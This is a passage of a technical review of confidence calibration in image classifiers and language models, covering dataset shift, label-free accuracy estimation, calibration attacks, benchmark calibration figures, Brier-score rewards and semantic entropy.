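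Two alternatives did only a little better. Averaging five separately trained last layers helped somewhat at the third cloud level but could hurt at the fifth. Using a Gaussian process (a model that represents uncertainty about its own fit) as the last layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Lehmann and colleagues also conclude that abstaining on the least confident 10% of images stops helping as the corruption gets worse. This test exaggerates the problem, because at 15% accuracy even a perfect ranking would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. Their other measure, the excess AURC, also depends on accuracy. The last column of the table therefore gives a rough NAURC (0 for a perfect ranking, 1 for a random one), which is their average excess AURC divided by $-a\log a$, where $a$ is the accuracy.

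| Images | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Approximate NAURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.71 |

So confidence still carries some information about errors under heavy cloud, but much less than on clean images.

### Would a penalty make an underconfident network worse?

A confidence penalty should worsen calibration on ordinary data if the network is already underconfident. It could improve the same network's calibration on shifted data, because the added underconfidence would offset the overconfidence caused by the shift.

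Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a different region. One of their training losses combined label smoothing ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) with the entropy penalty of Pereyra and colleagues ($\beta = 0.1$).

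Without recalibration, the combined penalty gave the lowest ECE on the changed data for seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary log loss. Neither penalty alone helped as consistently. For networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, the combination was best on six of the eight tasks, but it often worsened calibration on ordinary data. This matches the expected trade-off, but neither study tests the prediction directly, because Roschewitz and colleagues did not look separately at networks that were underconfident before the penalty, and Hekler and colleagues did not vary the training.

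After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than log loss, and the calibration set mattered more. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures unrelated to the task, equal in number to about 10% of the ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration on the changed data in all eight tasks, even for medical scans. Temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for changed data. The network can't classify a texture correctly, so these images presumably raise the fitted temperature. As with the penalty, calibration on ordinary data sometimes got worse.

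Averaging several networks was also effective, and under shift, recalibrating each network before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average. One likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence whenever the networks disagree. If three networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, their confidences are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.77, but the average distribution has a confidence of only 0.63. An average of calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident on ordinary data, which can offset the overconfidence caused by a shift. Adding textures as well often made the averages worse, perhaps because it lowered confidence too far.

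*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes choosing the temperature by a prediction's rank among the confidences, and argues that this makes the method less sensitive to shifts that rescale the logits but roughly preserve their ranking. But ranks can't reveal a general drop in accuracy, so the method would not by itself correct the kind of failure Lehmann and colleagues observed.

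### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a network stayed calibrated on new data, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy, and measuring accuracy would not require labels. Because calibration often fails under shift, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, estimate accuracy from the whole table of predictions, which has one row per input and one column per class.

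They noticed that a network that does badly on a dataset tends to assign most of the inputs to a few classes. They call the evenness of the predictions over the classes dispersity. High dispersity is a good sign, whereas high dispersion within a single softmax output suggests an error. One of their measures, the mutual information, contains both quantities:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n H(p_i)$$

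Here $p_i$ is the softmax output for input $i$ and $H$ is the entropy. The first term is large when the average output is spread evenly over the classes, and the second is small when each output puts most of its probability on one class.

Their preferred measure is the nuclear norm of the table, which is the sum of its singular values. If every output gives one class a probability of 1, and $n_k$ inputs go to class $k$, the nuclear norm is $\sum_k \sqrt{n_k}$. It is largest when all classes receive the same number of inputs. Dividing by the largest possible value puts it on a scale up to 1. For four inputs and two classes, the results are:

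| Predictions | Mean confidence | Scaled nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two certain predictions for each class | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Four certain predictions for the same class | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Four outputs of (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Mean confidence can't distinguish the first two cases, but the nuclear norm can.

Deng and colleagues tested how closely such measures follow accuracy across 95 corrupted versions of each test set. The next table gives the average $R^2$ of a straight-line fit after a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale. The threshold method calculates the share of images whose confidence exceeds a threshold fitted on ordinary data.

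| Dataset | Mean confidence | Threshold method | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, six networks | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, three networks | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
| Bird species, three networks | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.989 |

To estimate accuracy from the nuclear norm, a user first has to fit a line relating the two on labelled datasets with various corruptions. For ImageNet, several sets of real photographs and sketches were also close to this line.

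The method assumes that the classes are roughly balanced in the new data. It still worked when the rarest class had 40% as many images as the most common one, but at 10% its estimates were inaccurate and simpler confidence measures were more stable. It also gives only one number for a whole dataset, so it can be used to detect that a network is failing but not to identify individual errors.

### Manipulated inputs

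An attacker can also change inputs to distort a network's confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows that small changes to an image can do this without changing the predicted class. Because accuracy stays the same, measuring it won't detect the attack.

The worst case gives wrong answers full confidence and right answers the lowest confidence that still keeps them on top. With $K$ classes and accuracy $q$, the ECE could then reach

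$$(1-q) + q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

In the experiments, this kind of manipulation raised a ResNet's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.019 to 0.419 on traffic signs. It also distorts the ranking by placing errors above correct answers.

The ECE can miss a manipulation that only raises confidence. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the ResNet was right 96.6% of the time. Raising its mean confidence from 0.936 to 0.992 lowered the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028, a slight improvement, even though nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones, now had very high confidence.

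Existing detectors of manipulated images were generally less reliable against manipulations that distort the confidence without changing the predicted class than against those that change the class. Obadinma and colleagues tested recalibration, including splines and temperature scaling, and training on manipulated images, and conclude that significant limitations remain. They also propose a defence that raises low confidences after the network makes its prediction. This can restore the average confidence, but an adjustment based only on the confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same distorted score.

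Other research tries to prove limits on the damage. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of an input and derives a lower bound on the average confidence after a small change to the input. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extends the idea from the confidence of one prediction to calibration.

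Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound for each confidence bin that works with any trained network whose gradients are available. For changes of size at most $R$, the bound is

$$|\text{acc} - \text{conf}| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + LR$$

The first term is the gap on unchanged calibration data. The second allows for sampling error, where $m$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $\alpha$ is the error probability. The third allows for the change in confidence, where $L$ is the largest gradient of the confidence in the bin. With $m = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.14.

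On eight medical image datasets, the measured gap stayed below the bound in 90% to 99% of bins. On three others, where the test images differed from the calibration images, the share was lower and varied widely. For the two smaller vision transformers on the first eight datasets, the bound was typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured gap, which is too far to show much about how well calibrated the network was.

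It is not a strict guarantee either. The gradient at one point only approximates how confidence changes nearby, as Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge. The second term is also meant to cover any change in accuracy, but the inequality used to derive it bounds only chance variation in a sample. If a manipulation changes the predicted classes, accuracy can fall much further than that term allows.

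## Which of these methods carry over to language models?

All three methods carry over in some form, but each needs a confidence score for a whole answer, which a language model doesn't directly provide. Dispersion has to be measured by comparing the meanings of several answers instead of their wording, and it misses errors that the model repeats across them. The most promising change to training is to reward calibrated confidence. In one set of experiments, this did at least as well as fitting a separate confidence model afterwards.

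### Where the confidence comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its softmax assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens in Google's Gemma2-2B. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D let us treat the model as a four-class classifier. The methods from the earlier sections then apply unchanged.

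These methods are harder to apply to free-form answers, because a model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which doesn't indicate doubt about the city. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons before answering typically commits to an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer get high probabilities even if the reasoning was a guess. Many commercial models also don't expose their token probabilities. The alternatives are to ask the model to state its confidence, to sample several answers and see how far they agree, or to train a second model to predict whether an answer is right.

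### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

The most widely reported calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The prompt asks each model for an answer and an estimate of its confidence. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures as of 1 May 2026, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the calibration error of an equally accurate model whose confidence is always 100%.

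| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's confidence was hardly better calibrated than always claiming 100% confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, with updates up to September 2026, lists calibration errors from 20 to 57 for nine of its ten most accurate models. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page of August 2025, the ten most accurate models had errors from 34 to 80. The errors are lower in 2026 mostly because the models are more accurate. On average, the 2026 errors are 77% of what constant certainty would give, compared with 73% in 2025.

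The benchmark also makes models look more overconfident than they are. Its organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. On a benchmark that keeps only those 20, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. Newer models make different mistakes, so this affects them less.

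Wrong answer keys add to the measured calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions and answers and scored seven models before and after the corrections, with five runs per question. Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for every model, for instance from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were still clearly overconfident, although the set still contains 689 questions whose validity the reviewers could not establish.

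Results on other tasks vary a lot. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to tell generated portraits from real ones and state their confidence. Most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, by up to 29 points. The mean confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, although overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others can cancel out in an average. The July models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. It was up to 12.4 points higher on average for right answers, compared with at most 7.8 points for the June models.

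The same model family did much worse on mathematics. According to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its ability to resolve 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, but its confidence still helped pick out the promising ones. A mathematician could therefore use the model's confidence to decide which conjecture to try first, but not to predict how many it would resolve.

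*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In its test with buried evidence, 120 of the 167 wrong answers (72%) had a confidence above 80, and 15 had a confidence below 50. The paper also reports that answers with a confidence of 90 to 100 were right far less than 90% of the time, which indicates miscalibration. The count of confident errors can't establish this alone, because a calibrated model also makes some.

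### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token over a huge collection of text. Since log loss is a proper scoring rule and that much text is hard to memorise, a pretrained model's token probabilities should be fairly well calibrated. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning) and often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

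*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* compared open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The tuned models were visibly more overconfident, regardless of the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. So the overconfidence isn't limited to the material in the tuning set.

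Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then earns the same reward as an abstention, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other question sets.

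| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
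| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The first two rows and the last row use stated confidence. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, and the AUROC of 0.50 means that the stated confidence contained no information about errors. On the other question sets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which is again the value for a model that always states 100% confidence.

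### Recalibration

Any map from one score to a probability can recalibrate a stated confidence, but only if the confidence varies. For the model trained with the ordinary reward, a spline could do little more than replace "100%" with 63%. This would bring the ECE on HotpotQA close to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.50. Temperature scaling couldn't make this replacement, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, which remain infinite after dividing by $T$.

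Stated confidences also tend to take a few round values, such as 90 or 95. The cumulative spline of Gupta and colleagues assumes a continuous distribution, so a separate bin for each stated value probably works better.

The probabilities of the answer tokens look more suitable for recalibration. Damani and colleagues averaged them over the final answer and judged the result a poor baseline because its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36, but its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of all the methods they compared. An increasing spline fitted to labelled questions of the same kind would preserve the ranking of answers by confidence and should remove most of the calibration error. For multiple-choice questions, one can apply temperature scaling to the logits of the answer letters. The fitted temperature should be used only for scoring, since generating text with it would also change the answers.

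Damani and colleagues tested a more flexible kind of recalibration, training a second 7B model on labelled answers to predict whether each one was right. This cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.07 on HotpotQA, but on the other question sets it was still 0.24. A linear classifier on the first model's last-layer features gave an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the other sets. As with image networks, the correction was much less reliable on data unlike the calibration set. The second model also roughly doubles the computation needed to answer.

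### Label smoothing in fine-tuning

Label smoothing applies directly to fine-tuning, where every token in the vocabulary is a class. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without a smoothing factor of 0.1. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
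| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. ECE also fell on two other benchmarks. However, some figures for one benchmark are identical for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B, presumably because of a copying error.

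The smoothed targets alone can't explain the largest improvements. With so many classes, $\varepsilon/K$ is nearly zero, so the optimal output is about 90% of the true probability. That lowers confidence by at most ten points, but Gemma2's ECE fell by 22 to 34 points. Smoothing must also have changed what the model learned in some other way, perhaps by limiting overfitting.

Smoothing helped much less in the 3B and 1B versions of LLaMA3. The paper's explanation is that a small hidden layer limits the gaps between logits, which, with a large vocabulary, keeps the output from becoming very concentrated, so there is no overconfidence for smoothing to correct. But Gemma2-2B is also small, has an even larger vocabulary, and was the most overconfident of the three models in the table. The paper attributes this to a function that caps Gemma2's logits, which seems doubtful because such a cap shrinks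 the gaps between logits and so makes the output less concentrated.

The main experiments measure accuracy and calibration error, but not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In image networks, label smoothing harmed this ranking and lost its calibration advantage after temperature scaling, and either problem could occur here too.

### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence $q$, and receives

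$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The calibration term therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy.

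Log loss wouldn't work the same way. At $q = p$ the expected reward would be $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero has a reward of zero, so it would beat an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other bounded proper scoring rules, given a suitable weight on correctness.

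On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Much of the improvement comes from getting the average confidence right. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have given 0.235. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, about the same as with the separate classifier, and accuracy stayed at about 73%.

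The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did.

On the other question sets, the ECE was still 0.21, and the confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often summed to more than 1. These experiments also used a single 7B model, so the gain for larger models is still unknown.

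Reinforcement learning sometimes includes an entropy bonus, which resembles the confidence penalty but is meant to keep the model trying different solutions during training. It rewards a spread-out distribution over next tokens whether or not the answer is right, so it gives no direct incentive for calibration.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

The closest equivalent of softmax dispersion is token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution, usually averaged over the answer. Computing it requires only one answer, but it also rises when the same answer can be worded in several ways.

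Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings instead. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it for detecting hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, one samples $K$ answers to the same question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate language model. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

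$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

This requires no access to token probabilities. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version that does use them. This version groups the answers by comparing their multilingual embeddings, then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets ten differently worded sentences. The table shows three possible results. The last column gives the semantic entropy divided by its maximum, $\log 10$.

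| Meaning of the ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Canberra | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 10 Sydney | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy over wordings is the same in every row because no two sentences match. Semantic entropy correctly marks the second result as uncertain, but it can't distinguish the first from the third, where every answer is wrong.

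The share of the largest group, 60% in the second row, can serve as a confidence score, and a spline or another map can recalibrate it. With ten samples, its standard error is about 15 percentage points. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. More samples would help, but semantic entropy already takes several times as much computation as a single answer.

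Grouping also becomes harder as answers get longer. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy ignores how similar the answers are within a group and how far apart the groups are. Their alternative, which uses the similarity between every pair of answers, did better than semantic entropy with Phi3 and Llama3 on question answering, summarisation and translation. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, keep the grouping but compute the score from logits, arguing that softmax probabilities lose information about uncertainty. They also report a significant improvement. This fits the finding that, in image networks trained with label smoothing, the top logit contained information about errors that the softmax had discarded. Both teams were testing their own methods.

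### When the model repeats an error

*The Six Sigma Agent* describes the errors that semantic entropy detects as confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. These often vary between samples. A misconception learned from training data tends to stay the same, and when it does, neither semantic entropy nor a majority vote will reveal it. Redundancy can't correct an error that all the copies share, although the paper claims that its system guarantees reliable outputs through redundancy.

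Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its right answers stay the same when the questions are asked again. Of the 20 wrong answers, 12 vary between samples and 8 don't. Semantic entropy flags the 12 but gives the 8 the same score as the right answers, so its AUROC is 0.80. A user who accepts only consistent answers gets 88 answers, of which 9% are wrong. A recalibration map would correctly give each consistent answer a 91% probability of being right, but it couldn't identify the 8 errors.

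Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not solve this either. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to do so on factual multiple-choice questions. The trained confidence followed the model's accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it followed the consistency of the model's answers, so an error the model repeated consistently could still get high confidence. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.
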